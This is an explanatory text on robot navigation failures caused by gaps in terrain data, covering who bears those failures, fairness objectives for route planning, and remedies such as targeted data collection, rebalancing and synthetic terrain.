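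These estimates can identify recordings that made the robot worse, such as demonstrations by a careless driver. They are less useful for judging the effect of a whole terrain condition, because they assess one example at a time. Leaving out one of a thousand similar frames of mud may change almost nothing, even though leaving out all of them could make the robot much worse. When a terrain is missing from the data, there are no examples to leave out. CUPID can also score new demonstrations, but engineers would still need to record some in mud to estimate how much the lack of mud data hurt performance.

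## Judging who bears the failures

A robot that does worse on certain ground will do worse for certain people, even if its software has no information about them. Unpaved roads are more common in the countryside and in poor settlements, and wide, well-kept sidewalks in affluent neighbourhoods. Snow falls every winter in some regions and never in others. Engineers who trace a robot's failures on mud to missing data therefore still need to find out who lives in muddy areas.

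### From terrain to districts

In its 400 test runs, the invented delivery robot failed on 1.5% of runs on pavement, 10% on gravel and 40% on mud. In District A, 95% of trips are on pavement and 5% on gravel, so the expected failure rate is

0.95 × 0.0147 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.019

or 1.9%. The muddier district from the earlier example, District B, has 50% pavement, 20% gravel and 30% mud, and an expected rate of 14.7%. That is nearly eight times as high, although the robot does equally well on each type of ground in both districts.

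The rates on the same type of ground may also differ between districts. With pₖ and rₖ as the share and failure rate of condition k in each district, the gap between the districts has two parts:

R_B − R_A = Σₖ (pₖᴮ − pₖᴬ) r̄ₖ + Σₖ p̄ₖ (rₖᴮ − rₖᴬ)

The bars denote the average of the two districts. The first sum is the effect of the districts having different terrain, and the second is the effect of different failure rates on the same terrain. Here the second sum is zero, so the whole 12.8-point gap comes from the mix of terrain. Engineers who checked only whether the districts had equal failure rates on each terrain would miss the gap.

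Failures also vary within District B, because the robot can reach some households by pavement and others only by a muddy track. If the richer households are on the paved streets, comparing the two districts by average income would understate the gap in failures between rich and poor.

### Danger, poor service and no service

Some failures endanger people who never ordered a delivery. In March 2026 two delivery robots crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). This was probably not a terrain failure, since the article discusses the difficulty of seeing clean glass, but a robot sliding on a muddy bank could also endanger bystanders. In WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026), a resident who had to step out of a robot's way worries about the effect on people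 who depend on sidewalks to get around.

Customers suffer a different harm when deliveries arrive late or not at all. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) lists terrain, road conditions and weather among the factors that can significantly affect these robots' efficiency. A late delivery matters more to someone who cannot easily go out to a shop.

The operator can also avoid an area altogether, so its residents get no service and have no failures to report. The table shows what happens if each district requests 1,000 trips.

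| Operator's choice | Total failures | Completed in A | Completed in B | Failure rate on attempted trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve both districts | 166 | 981 | 853 | 8.3% |
| Serve both, but refuse trips over mud | 46 | 981 | 673 | 2.7% |
| Withdraw from District B | 19 | 981 | 0 | 1.9% |

Withdrawing cuts the failure rate from 8.3% to 1.9%, so the robot appears much more reliable although it has not changed. The withdrawal prevents 147 failures but eliminates 853 successful deliveries, or 5.8 for each failure prevented. Refusing only the muddy trips eliminates 1.5 successful deliveries for each failure prevented, but only people who live along muddy routes lose deliveries.

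Operators can make this loss visible by reporting the share of requested trips that they complete:

S = a(1 − R)

Here a is the share of requests that the operator accepts and R is the failure rate on those trips. For District B, S is 85.3% with full service, 67.3% without the muddy trips and 0% after the service is withdrawn. The count of requests should come from before the withdrawal, because people stop asking for a service they cannot get.

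Whether the operator should withdraw depends on what the failures do. If the robots mostly get stuck in ruts and staff can collect them, withdrawal would cause residents to lose a lot for a small gain in safety. If the robots slide into the road, residents may prefer to have none. Hoodline (2026) reports that the city council in Glendale, California, voted in April to reinstate a moratorium on delivery robots. In Chicago, aldermen capped or halted the robots' expansion after residents and disability-rights advocates raised concerns about sidewalk access and safety. Elected councils made those decisions, whereas an operator can withdraw without asking anyone.

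### Theories of justice as navigation objectives

Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, turned theories of distributive justice, which concern how to share benefits and burdens, into objectives that a route planner can calculate. Their example is a simulated drone that searches Oxford for victims after a disaster. Because the drone flies, terrain does not affect the results, but the same objectives could apply to where a ground robot goes.

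A planner can aim to be fair to places or to people. In the table, cᵢ is the number of visits to region i, and p(a) is the share of the people found who belong to group a.

| Principle | Objective |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Make each p(a) equal to the group's share of the city's population |
| Priority for the worst-off, after the philosopher John Rawls | Maximise the smallest cᵢ or the smallest p(a) |
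| Minimum standard | Keep every cᵢ or p(a) above a chosen threshold |
| Extra weight for the worse-off | Maximise Σ g(cᵢ) or Σ g(p(a)), where g is a function such as the square root |
| Affirmative action | Bring the shares as close as possible to a chosen target |

With the square root, increasing one region's visits from one to four adds as much to the total as increasing another's from nine to sixteen. The planner therefore raises the total most by sending the drone to rarely visited regions.

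The simulated drone started from a fire station in the city centre and used data from the 2011 census. A simple plan searched about 1 km² around the station thoroughly, because many people live there. Many of them are students, so more than half of the people it found were aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the city's population. The plan did not use anyone's age, so this is indirect discrimination, in which a rule that does not mention a group still has worse effects on it. The plan also conflicts with the disaster-response principle of first helping those most at risk, who may include older people living further out.

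Brandão and colleagues then used a search program that tries many routes and keeps those that best balance finding more people against matching the city's mix of ages. On these routes, 17% to 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24. The fairer routes found fewer people, because older residents live further from the centre and are more spread out. No route matched the city's age mix exactly.

However, the route that found the most people found slightly more than the simple plan and was much fairer. Greater fairness meant finding fewer people only among routes that were already efficient. An operator should therefore look for a better plan before deciding that fairer service would mean finding too few people.

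Standard route planners handle this kind of objective poorly because they add up a separate score for each step, but the effect of the next step on the age mix depends on whom the drone has already found. As a shortcut, the researchers scored each map cell by how closely its residents matched the whole city and added up the scores. The resulting routes were about twice as unfair. A neighbourhood of mostly older people scores badly under this rule, even though visiting it would balance a route full of students.

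When fairness was defined as finding equal numbers of men and women, the planner found fewer of both than when it aimed to match the city's actual mix. It could not come close to equal shares for every age band or ethnic group because the groups differ so much in size. Balancing a route by ethnicity still left it unbalanced by age and gender.

Part of the problem is that p(a) is a share of the people found, so a planner can raise one group's share by finding fewer people from the others. Maximising the lowest within-group chance of being found would not reward this.

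All of these objectives for people require data on who lives where. Brandão (2020), in a shorter paper with the same main title, notes that such data may be hard to obtain in humanitarian work and suggests that fairness between locations may still be worth pursuing.

### Whether a terrain gap is unfair

*Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) sorts sources of bias by whether they lie in the data, the model, the robot's use or the surrounding society. Uneven terrain coverage fits the paper's description of sampling bias, in which some people or environmental characteristics are less likely to enter the data. The robot's use can then reinforce the bias through a feedback loop, because a system that serves one group more often becomes better suited to that group. For example, if the operator withdraws from District B, the robot will stop recording mud there,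 and the next model will have no more data on that mud than this one.

Mud could stand in for a customer's income or region, even though a robot that gets stuck in it does so whether the customer is rich or poor. Terrain is not itself a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as age, sex or religion that discrimination law covers, but it could correlate with traits that matter for fairness. Londoño and colleagues describe a similar problem in a model that predicts loan defaults. The model can discriminate without any data on ethnicity because it learns that people from certain postcodes are more likely to default, and postcode can correspond to racial origin. Removing income from the robot's inputs would not help, because they never included it.

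Any link between terrain and income needs local evidence, because steep streets have expensive houses in some cities and informal settlements in others. Countries also differ in which characteristics their discrimination laws protect.

Another objection, which holds for part of the gap, is that some ground is dangerous for any vehicle and a developer is not to blame for a flooded track. But if human couriers reach the same houses all winter, the ground is passable and the limit lies in the robot or its training. In the invented experiment with and without mud data, adding the mud recordings removed 22 points of a 30-point gap. Those 22 points result from the developers' choice of where to collect data, although recording in mud costs more and puts the robot at risk. Removing the other 8 points might require a different robot, better sensors or a paved road, and the local government is responsible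 for the road.

Residents usually cannot control the robot's training data or the condition of their road. Brandão and colleagues describe luck egalitarianism, the theory that inequality is unfair only when it comes from things beyond a person's control. Under this theory, someone who cannot afford to leave an unpaved street has a stronger claim to better service than someone who bought a remote house for its view.

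### Equal rates, a minimum standard or priority for the worst-off

The three targets can favour different decisions. Suppose that retraining the robot with more mud data would cut its failure rate on mud from 40% to 20% but raise the rate on pavement from 1.5% to 2%. The table shows the share of requested trips completed.

| Option | District A | District B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present robot | 98.1% | 85.3% | 12.8 points |
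| Retrain with more mud data | 97.6% | 91.0% | 6.6 points |
| Withdraw from District B | 98.1% | 0% | 98.1 points |
| Withdraw from both districts | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

If the standard is equal failure rates, the only option that meets it is to withdraw from both districts, which helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A gap between the districts is a useful warning, but a developer who only tries to close it may do so by making the better service worse.

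The result also depends on which outcome the developer compares. Londoño and colleagues report that a common test for demographic parity requires one group's rate of good outcomes to be at least 80% of the other's. The robot's completion rate in District B is 87% of its rate in District A, so it passes, even though it fails nearly eight times as often in District B.

The effect of a **minimum standard** depends on its threshold. The present robot already meets a standard of 80% completed trips, so that standard would give its operator no reason to improve the robot. A standard of 90% in both districts would leave retraining as the only acceptable option. Someone must therefore justify the threshold, but a regulator can easily check a clear one. For robot taxis, Brandão and colleagues suggest guaranteeing fair waiting times in all areas of a city. A proposal in Route Fifty's *As Self-Driving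 Cars Hit the Streets, New Equity Concerns Emerge* (2022) would require driverless vehicles to serve every part of a community.

**Priority for the worst-off.** Retraining is the best option under this target because it gives the worse-served district a completion rate of 91.0%, the highest of any option. This holds even if other people lose more than that district gains. With 20,000 trips in District A and 1,000 in District B, retraining would lead to about 101 fewer completed deliveries in District A and 57 more in District B. A milder rule gives extra weight to the worse-off, but the result depends on whether it counts districts or trips. If the rule uses the square root of the completion rate, retraining ranks higher when each district counts once, but the present robot does when each trip counts once.

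For physical danger, a minimum standard is the best of the three. A limit on the risk of injury should apply in every district, since good deliveries elsewhere do not compensate a person hit by a robot. For service, priority for the worst-off is a better way to choose among the options that stay within that limit. Under this rule, withdrawal counts as a complete loss of service, and matching another district never justifies making one worse. Operators should still report the losses in other districts so that the public can judge whether they are too high.

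### Where driverless cars and delivery robots operate

Service areas change quickly. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with public Waymo service in September 2026. The next month, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

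Moulds, in *How Do Self-Driving Vehicles Like Waymo Impact Urban Mobility*, compared an early map of Waymo's Los Angeles service with a map of poverty. The service covered affluent areas such as Santa Monica and Beverly Hills but left out South and East Los Angeles. The evidence is weak because Moulds compared the maps by eye and did not calculate how many people in each income group had service. Wallpaper's *Waymo brings more self-driving cars to California* describes an expansion that added Echo Park, Silver Lake and Ladera Heights, with direct trips from Mid-City to Inglewood.

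The places a company leaves out are not always poor. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* describes an early test in San Francisco that excluded downtown, where people took the most ride-hailing trips. It attributes the choice to the difficulty of driving on narrow streets among pedestrians and cyclists.

Law and demand also affect where companies operate. Understanding AI's *Waymo's next five cities are all in red states* links Waymo's choice of test cities to favourable state laws. Trips with human drivers are unevenly spread too. San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA) found that nearly two-thirds of California's ride-hailing trips were in three counties.

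Human-driven services still provide a useful baseline. Anne Brown studied more than 6.3 million Lyft trips taken in Los Angeles County in late 2016, according to *The Equalizer* in Transfers Magazine. Ride-hailing served neighbourhoods housing 99.8% of the county's people, according to the abstract quoted by the John Locke Foundation. Calculating the same percentage for driverless cars would be a better test of who is left out than comparing maps by eye.

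People inside a service area may still be unable to use the service. Alcala Kovalski, Freemark and colleagues found in *Steering Autonomous Vehicles Toward Equity* that, in most scenarios, driverless ride-hailing would meaningfully improve access to jobs and public amenities only if fares were less than half those usually charged for human-driven rides. Even then, people with low incomes probably could not afford it. *Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems* (2026) cites similar findings for shared transport, where large differences in actual service can persist even after companies place infrastructure in disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

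Planning can change who gets some of the benefits. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) modelled public transport combined with driverless cars in Chicago. Switching to an objective that accounted for equity improved access to jobs mainly in southern and western zones near the city's core.

People whose streets are left out of a self-driving service may also miss a safety benefit. Waymo estimates that by the end of June 2026 its cars had spared at least 841 people from injury over 270 million miles, or about three people per million miles.

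California has made fair access a goal, but does not test for it when a company expands. The California Public Utilities Commission set goals for driverless passenger services that include better transport for disadvantaged and low-income communities, and required quarterly data to track progress. In August 2026 its staff approved a larger area for Waymo. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) states that staff could consider only whether the company's passenger safety plan met the rules. San Diego's public transport agency had objected that stopped cars could block buses and trolleys, and that cities should have a say in whether the service operates there. Staff ruled these objections outside the scope of the review. Several organisations of blind people supported the expansion.

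The statewide figures are averages. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million requested trips in the last quarter of 2025, with 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips. Waymo could have failed to fulfill 90% of the requests in an area with 5% of the total, and the statewide average could still have been 95.5%.

None of this evidence measures failures by terrain and population together, for either driverless cars or delivery robots. California's data comes close to covering population, because companies must list the census tract of each trip (Streetsblog California, *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision*, 2020). Researchers would also need to know what ground each trip crossed and whether the trip failed. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) found that delivery robots can record the width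 and surface regularity of sidewalks as they work, and researchers could match those records with census data. But the robots would record only the streets they already use, so someone would have to survey the others separately.

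## Repairing the data: new places, rebalancing and synthetic terrain

When a robot fails on some terrain because its training data includes little or none of it, engineers can record more of that terrain, change how much each existing example counts in training, or create artificial examples. New recordings take the longest because they depend on transport, permission and the weather, so a team should plan them first and try the other repairs while it waits. Any of these changes can make the robot perform worse on common terrain.

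### Choosing where to record next

The invented delivery robot fails on 14.7% of trips in District B. Mud accounts for 12 of those percentage points, gravel for 2 and pavement for 0.7, so even perfect performance on gravel would lower the overall rate by only 2 points. In the invented experiment with and without mud data, 20 hours of mud recordings cut failures on mud by 22 points. That would lower the rate in District B by 0.30 × 22, or 6.6 points. A team can rank terrain conditions in the same way:

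benefit per hour = pₖ × hₖ × (expected fall in rₖ) / (hours of recording)

Here pₖ is the condition's share of the deployment mix, rₖ its failure rate and hₖ the average harm from a failure.

The expected fall in failure rate is the hardest part to estimate. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, which concerns robot arms, extrapolates its curves to predict how much performance would improve with more data on each factor. It then puts the whole collection budget into the most promising factor or divides it among the best few. A condition with a high failure rate is a poor choice for further collection if its curve has levelled off.

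The ranking also leaves out conditions that nobody has tested, since they have no failure rate. *Mulligan* (2026), a method for teaching robots through demonstrations, deals with this by using both failures and coverage to choose where demonstrations start. The first demonstrations start from evenly spread positions. In later rounds, some start where the robot failed, and the rest start as far as possible from all the earlier ones. Even coverage alone was not enough, because a small region still accounted for almost all the failures. A team collecting terrain data could spend part of each trip on conditions where the robot fails and the rest on combinations of conditions missing from the data.

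New places usually help more than extra hours at old ones. The sidewalk study found about 15% fewer failures with each doubling of locations. But new data can also make performance worse. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), researchers gave robot arms extra demonstrations in conditions where they had done badly. Performance improved in those conditions but got worse in a few others. Adding mud recordings could likewise change how a robot drives on gravel.

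### Ground that drivers avoid

Recordings from a muddy farm may not represent its mud. Suppose half of the muddy patches are firm and the robot gets stuck on 5% of them, while the other half are soft and it gets stuck on 70%. The failure rate over all patches is 37.5%. If the driver steers around nine in ten of the soft patches, the rate in the recordings is

(0.50 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.70) / 0.55 = 10.9%

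More hours of the same driving would not correct this, and neither would crowd-sourced data if thousands of drivers all avoid the soft patches.

Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022), in *How Does It Feel?*, ran into a related limit with an off-road vehicle. From about five hours of driving, they labelled each 2 × 2 m patch of ground by how strongly the vehicle shook on it. On courses of 400 to 3,150 m, their system needed up to 57% fewer human interventions than one that only mapped obstacles. But the model could not learn to score obstacles that the vehicle had never driven over, so the researchers added a separate rule that blocks tall ones, such as trees, but would not keep the vehicle out of a flat bog.

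To reduce the bias, a team can choose routes by a fixed rule before the driver sees the ground, and keep a winch and a recovery crew nearby. Drivers should still be free to refuse, but should record where and why. For patches too dangerous to cross, someone can measure the depth and firmness with a probe to label them without risking the robot.

### Undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE and penalties

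If the data contains few examples of a condition, engineers can give those examples more influence. Procopio, Mulligan and Grudic (2010) studied this for outdoor robots that learn as they drive, in *Coping with imbalanced training data for improved terrain prediction*. Stereo cameras can distinguish ground from obstacles nearby but not far away. The robot therefore uses the nearby results as labels to train a model that recognises ground and obstacles by their appearance, then applies the model to distant terrain. In an open field, nearly all the nearby labels are ground, so the model tends to miss the few obstacles.

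The researchers compared four remedies. The table shows how each would treat 900 examples of ground and 100 of obstacles.

| Method | Change to the training data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Keep only 100 of the ground examples | Discards much of the variety in the ground |
| Oversampling | Use each obstacle example nine times | The model may memorise the same 100 obstacles |
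| SMOTE | Create 800 new obstacle examples between existing ones | Some of the blends may be unrealistic |
| Biased penalties | Count each mistake on an obstacle nine times | Wrong labels count nine times too |

SMOTE takes an example xᵢ, picks one of its nearest neighbours xⱼ from the same class, and creates a new point between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. This works best on short lists of measurements, such as colour values. Halfway between two shades of mud is probably another shade of mud, but a blend of two photographs is a double exposure. SMOTE also cannot reach beyond the existing examples. From mud with 20% and 30% water, it can create mud with 25% water but not 50%.

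Procopio and colleagues found that correcting the imbalance improved predictions of distant terrain by a statistically significant amount. Their models were much simpler than the deep networks that most robots now use, so the remedies need retesting on current systems.

Their earlier paper, *Learning in Dynamic Environments with Ensemble Selection for Autonomous Outdoor Robot Navigation*, shows a limit of rebalancing. They point out that a model trained on one image cannot identify a distant obstacle unless the image has an example of it nearby. So they kept the models from earlier images and combined those that best fitted the current one, which in effect let the robot use examples from places it had already passed. The robot would still have no example of an obstacle that appeared in none of the earlier images.

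### How balancing changes the predictions

Guaman Castro and colleagues also balanced their data, using two high-cost frames for every low-cost frame. Their driving tests compared complete systems, so the 57% figure does not show how much the balancing contributed.

Balancing makes a model overestimate the probability of the rare condition. Suppose 20% of the original frames are high-cost, which is odds of 1 to 4. Rebalancing to two high-cost frames for every low-cost one multiplies those odds by eight. If a patch has a 10% chance of being rough, given its appearance, the odds are 1 to 9. A model trained on the balanced data would put them at 8 to 9, or a 47% chance, and the robot might avoid ground that is usually smooth. If the model outputs probabilities, engineers can correct them by dividing the odds by eight. If it outputs a single cost, they need to check it against the original mix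 of frames.

Strong weights can lower the score on the rare classes they are meant to help. *How Sampling Strategy Affects Imbalance Mitigation in LiDAR Segmentation* (Savva, Kyrkou and Theocharides, 2026) compared 11 approaches using two networks, KPConv and RandLA-Net, on three sets of 3D scans, none from off-road driving. The table gives mIoU in percent for four of them.

| Approach | Aerial scans, KPConv | Aerial scans, RandLA-Net | Indoor scans, KPConv | Indoor scans, RandLA-Net | Photo-based and synthetic scenes, KPConv | Photo-based and synthetic scenes, RandLA-Net |
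|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80.0 | 76.8 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 53.5 |
| Inverse frequency, 1/nₖ | 67.8 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 60.4 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Mild weights, 1/nₖ^0.1 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 63.0 | 63.7 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| LDAM, wider margins for rare classes | 80.7 | 79.2 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 52.3 |

In the aerial scans, the most common class had 641 times as many points as the rarest. Inverse-frequency weights make each point in the rarest class count 641 times as much as a point in the most common class, while the mild weights make it count only about twice as much. With KPConv, the inverse-frequency weights lowered the score for poles by 31.9 points and for fences by 30.0.

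Extra false alarms are a likely reason. Suppose a scan has 100 points on poles and 64,100 on other things. A model that finds every pole point but mislabels 0.5% of the others (about 320) as poles has an overlap score of 100/420, or 24%. A more cautious model that finds 60 pole points and mislabels only 10 others scores 60/110, or 55%. The first model could be better for a robot that must not hit poles. Engineers should therefore look at missed hazards and false alarms as well as the overlap score.

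The average can also hide large changes. On the indoor scans with RandLA-Net, one weighting method raised the score for bookcases by 19.8 points, but the average over all classes rose by only 1 point. Savva and colleagues recommend avoiding inverse-frequency weights. Their results cover only two networks but are a good reason to start with equal weights and then try mild ones.

### How much did balancing help DesertFormer?

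*DesertFormer* (Chebolu, 2026) combines several remedies in a model that labels desert images. Its dataset has 4,176 images and ten classes, with sky filling 37.8% of the labelled area and logs only 0.07%. To compensate, Chebolu weighted each log pixel at 5.0 and each sky pixel at 0.4 during training. Chebolu also pasted logs, flowers and dry bushes from some images into others, and used a training objective that partly rewards overlap between the predicted and labelled areas.

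The paper describes the weights as inversely proportional to frequency, but they vary much less than that. Sky pixels are 540 times as common as log pixels, but a log pixel has only 12.5 times the weight of a sky pixel, so sky still counts about 43 times as much as logs in total.

DesertFormer's mIoU was 64.4%, compared with 41.0% for an older model. The paper gives the gain as 24.2 points, but these two scores differ by 23.4. The models also have different architectures. The older one used a small network that Chebolu had chosen for quick tests on an ordinary processor, and DesertFormer used a larger transformer. Let S be the score for each combination of architecture and training method. The gain is then

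S(new, balanced) − S(old) = [S(new, plain) − S(old)] + [S(new, balanced) − S(new, plain)]

The first bracket is the effect of the architecture and the second is the effect of balancing. Chebolu did not train the new architecture without balancing, so only their total is known.

The scores for each class give a rough upper limit on part of balancing's effect. DesertFormer scored 52.0% on logs, 51.1% on dry bushes and 62.1% on flowers. If it would have scored zero on all three without balancing, and balancing didn't affect the other classes, balancing would account for 16.5 of the 23.4 points. The true figure could be much lower, since a better architecture would probably have found some of these objects anyway.

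Chauhan and colleagues separated such effects using their street scans from Bhopal. For each of two architectures, they trained one version with class weights, an overlap-based objective and fewer building points, and other versions without one or two of these. For one architecture, the best version left out the overlap-based objective, so a remedy can be unhelpful even when the full combination works well.

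DesertFormer's results also show that rarity is not the only cause of low scores. The lowest score, 40.2%, was for ground clutter, which covers 60 times as much of the image area as logs. In bright sun, the model confuses clutter with bare ground and dry grass because all three are nearly the same colour. Chebolu suggests adding depth measurements, which could help separate them when giving clutter more weight in training would not.

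The score for logs is also uncertain, because the logs in all 317 validation images would together fill less than a quarter of one image. Pasting gives the model more views of logs against new backgrounds, but it adds no new logs. Pasting would also be harder with mud, because a patch of mud has to fit the slope and drainage of the ground around it.

### Merging rare classes

Merging the rare classes into larger ones can also raise a low score. *OFFSEG* (Viswanath, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reduced the 20 classes in RELLIS-3D to sky, traversable, non-traversable and obstacle. A network called HRNet then scored 80.8%. In the original tests by Jiang and colleagues, the same type of network scored 51.6% on the full set of classes and zero on logs.

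Merging classes can raise a score without any change in the model. Suppose an image has 900 pixels of grass and 100 of mud, and the model labels all of them as grass. The overlap is 90% for grass and 0% for mud, so the average is 45%. If the testers merge both classes into "traversable", the same predictions score 100%. The model still cannot recognise mud, but the new score no longer reflects this. OFFSEG merges grass, mud, puddles and concrete in this way.

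Merging classes can be useful when the robot would treat them alike. For example, a robot has to avoid both logs and poles, so it may not need to tell them apart. Engineers can check whether merging also improves learning by training one model on the detailed labels and another on the merged labels, then scoring both on the merged classes. If the scores are the same, merging made the test easier but did not improve learning.

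OFFSEG groups the traversable pixels by colour and labels each group to recover the lost detail. Its classifier labelled 97.3% of sample patches correctly, but the researchers did not measure how accurately the whole process marked mud or grass in complete images, because they considered the true boundaries too vague.

### Altered copies of real images

Engineers can also create new training images by changing existing ones. In *Impact of data augmentation on labelling confidence*, Chiodini, Polato and colleagues (2025) turned 169 labelled images from a park into as many as 6,084 by cropping and mirroring them, changing their colours and adding noise.

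The extra images did not make the model more accurate. Compared with cropping alone, using every method lowered the overlap from 98% to 96% for paths and from 70% to 64% for vegetation other than grass. The model did become more confident, with the median share of path pixels above 99.7% confidence rising from 75% to as much as 85%.

Higher confidence helps only if the model is right. If its confidence in wrong labels also rises, a planner that relies on confident labels will take more risks. The test images came from the same park as the training images, so the study does not show how the model would behave on unfamiliar ground. Mirroring and recolouring pictures of a dry park also adds no examples of flooded paths to the training data.

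### Generating terrain that matches the robot's ability

Robots that learn by trial and error in simulation need terrain that is neither too easy nor too hard. *Adaptive Diffusion Terrain Generator for Autonomous Uneven Terrain Navigation* (Yu, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents ADTG, a program that creates new terrain as the robot improves. It uses a diffusion model trained on 3,000 height maps of real ground. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in steps.

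ADTG first measures the robot's success rate s on each of several terrains, and gives each terrain the weight

w = exp(−(s − s*)² / σ²)

where s* is the target success rate and σ controls how quickly the weight falls away from the target. With s* = 60% and σ = 20%, a terrain with a success rate of 60% has a weight of 1, one with 90% has about 0.1 and one with 10% has about 0.002. The program adds noise to the height maps, averages them using these weights, and removes the noise to produce a new, realistic terrain. Adding more noise makes the result less like the originals, so ADTG adds more when the training terrains have become too similar.

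In simulation, a wheeled robot trained this way succeeded in 87% of runs on 30 new terrains. A robot trained on real height maps, selected to suit its ability but never altered, succeeded in 67%. One trained on terrain from adjustable templates succeeded in 43%. Since the real maps alone did worse, creating new terrain seems to have helped.

Outdoors, the wheeled robot succeeded in 80% of runs in six settings, including grass, forest, mud and gravel, and in 45% of runs on dunes, compared with 71% and 34% for the best competing navigation system. With 36 routes in each setting, the 95% margins of error on those differences are about 8 and 13 points, so the 11-point lead on dunes could be chance. The competing systems also differed in much more than their training terrain.

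A test with a four-legged robot better isolates the effect of terrain, because the two learned walking policies it compared differed mainly in the ground they had trained on. The researchers trained both by the same method, one on ADTG terrain and one on template terrain, and tested them on a 1.2 km outdoor loop. The robot rolled over twice with the ADTG policy, 11 times with the template policy and six times with its built-in controller. These results come from a single loop.

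Later work extends the idea. *ADEPT* (Yu, Xu and Liu, 2025) added a vegetation layer and simulated the errors of a stereo camera. *FCTS* (2026), for legged robots, chooses what terrain to generate next based on where a policy fails. It targets combinations, such as an irregular surface with narrow footholds, that a robot may have practised on separately but not together. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) leaves the terrain unchanged and chooses harder paths across it as the robot improves.

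### Rescaling one room into many

In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Robot Navigation Generalization through Scenario Augmentation*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found an easier way to vary the training scenes for an indoor robot. They simulated one 8 × 8 m room and, in each attempt, multiplied every distance by a random factor ρ before passing it to the policy. With ρ = 2, a wall 3 m away appeared to be 6 m away. They then divided the policy's chosen speed by ρ and left the turning rate unchanged, so in this example the simulated robot followed the same path at half the size.

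In a crowded real room, all five policies reached all three goals, and the new one was only slightly faster. In a larger space with a corridor, the new policy reached all five goals in 53 seconds, while the others reached between two and four and took at least 82 seconds. The new policy therefore helped mainly where the real space differed from the training room.

The method works because simple geometry gives the correct speed for the larger room. No similar rule converts a drive over gravel into a drive over mud, because multiplying the distances does not change how the wheels grip or sink.

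### Choosing altered examples by the robot's reaction

A team that can create thousands of altered images still has to decide which ones to use. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, studied this with simulated robot arms. They changed things that should not affect the task, such as the lighting or the colour of the table, and measured how much the policy's action changed:

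d = average of ‖a_altered − a_original‖

They call this action drift. Across 22 kinds of change, failure rates tended to be higher where drift was greater, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.88 on two tasks. The method can therefore find likely weaknesses without running the policy through the task.

The researchers then trained the policy further on a few altered examples, paired with the correct actions from the original demonstrations. They compared three ways of choosing the examples: at random, by the most drift, and to cover different kinds of reaction. The table shows success rates with 20 added examples for passing a cube between two arms and 30 for stacking cubes.

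| Examples added | Passing, original scene | Passing, altered scenes | Stacking, original scene | Stacking, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 30% | 90% | 32% |
| Random | 80% | 56% | 87% | 60% |
| Most drift | 90% | 74% | 92% | 63% |
| Varied reactions | 97% | 96% | 90% | 76% |
| A much larger random set | 100% | 100% | 88% | 89% |

Variety mattered because the examples with the most drift often showed the same weakness. Unlike the varied set, the random examples made the policy worse at passing cubes in the original scene. In the altered scenes, the much larger random set did better than the varied set on both tasks, so careful selection mainly reduces the number of examples needed. The results are averages over only three training runs. The selected examples also helped less with new kinds of change, especially in stacking.

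For a ground robot, this method suits only changes that should not affect its driving, such as shadows on gravel. If engineers edited an image to make dry clay look wet and kept the original action, they would teach the robot to drive onto wet clay at full speed.

### The difference between simulated and real soil

ADTG changes the shape of the ground, while the simulator handles its physics. Yu and colleagues note that fully simulating sand, mud and snow takes a great deal of computing, so they randomly varied the simulator's physical settings during training instead. This helped the robot learn to move in arcs on slippery ground, which kept it from getting stuck, but they say the method does not fully solve the problem.

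A simple simulator treats the ground as a hard surface with a friction coefficient μ, so the greatest possible grip under a load N is

F = μN

A standard formula for soil is

F = cA + N tan φ

where c is the soil's cohesion, A is the area of contact and φ is its angle of internal friction. In dry sand, c is close to zero, and the two formulas agree if μ = tan φ. In saturated clay under a quick load, φ is close to zero, so grip depends on the contact area and hardly at all on the load. If a robot picks up a parcel that doubles its weight, the simple simulator doubles its grip. On the clay, its grip would barely change, and the extra weight would push the wheels deeper.

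No choice of μ reproduces this for every load, so training with many random values of μ does not fully prepare a robot for clay. A hard surface also cannot form ruts or pile up in front of a wheel. Synthetic terrain is therefore most useful for gaps in slope, roughness and obstacles. For soft ground, engineers need real recordings, or a soil model checked against real wheels on the same kind of soil.

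### Choosing a repair

The choice of repair depends mainly on how many examples of the condition the data contains and how many places they come from. The model's error on its own training examples also helps in deciding. If that error is already close to zero on mud, giving the mud examples extra weight will correct almost nothing, and the model probably needs examples of more varied mud.

| Examples of the condition | Error on those training examples | First repair to try |
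|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot be measured | Record real ground, or generate terrain if only its shape is missing |
| From one or two places | Low | Record at new places |
| From many places, but a small share of the data | High, while the error on common ground is low | Use mild weights or oversampling |
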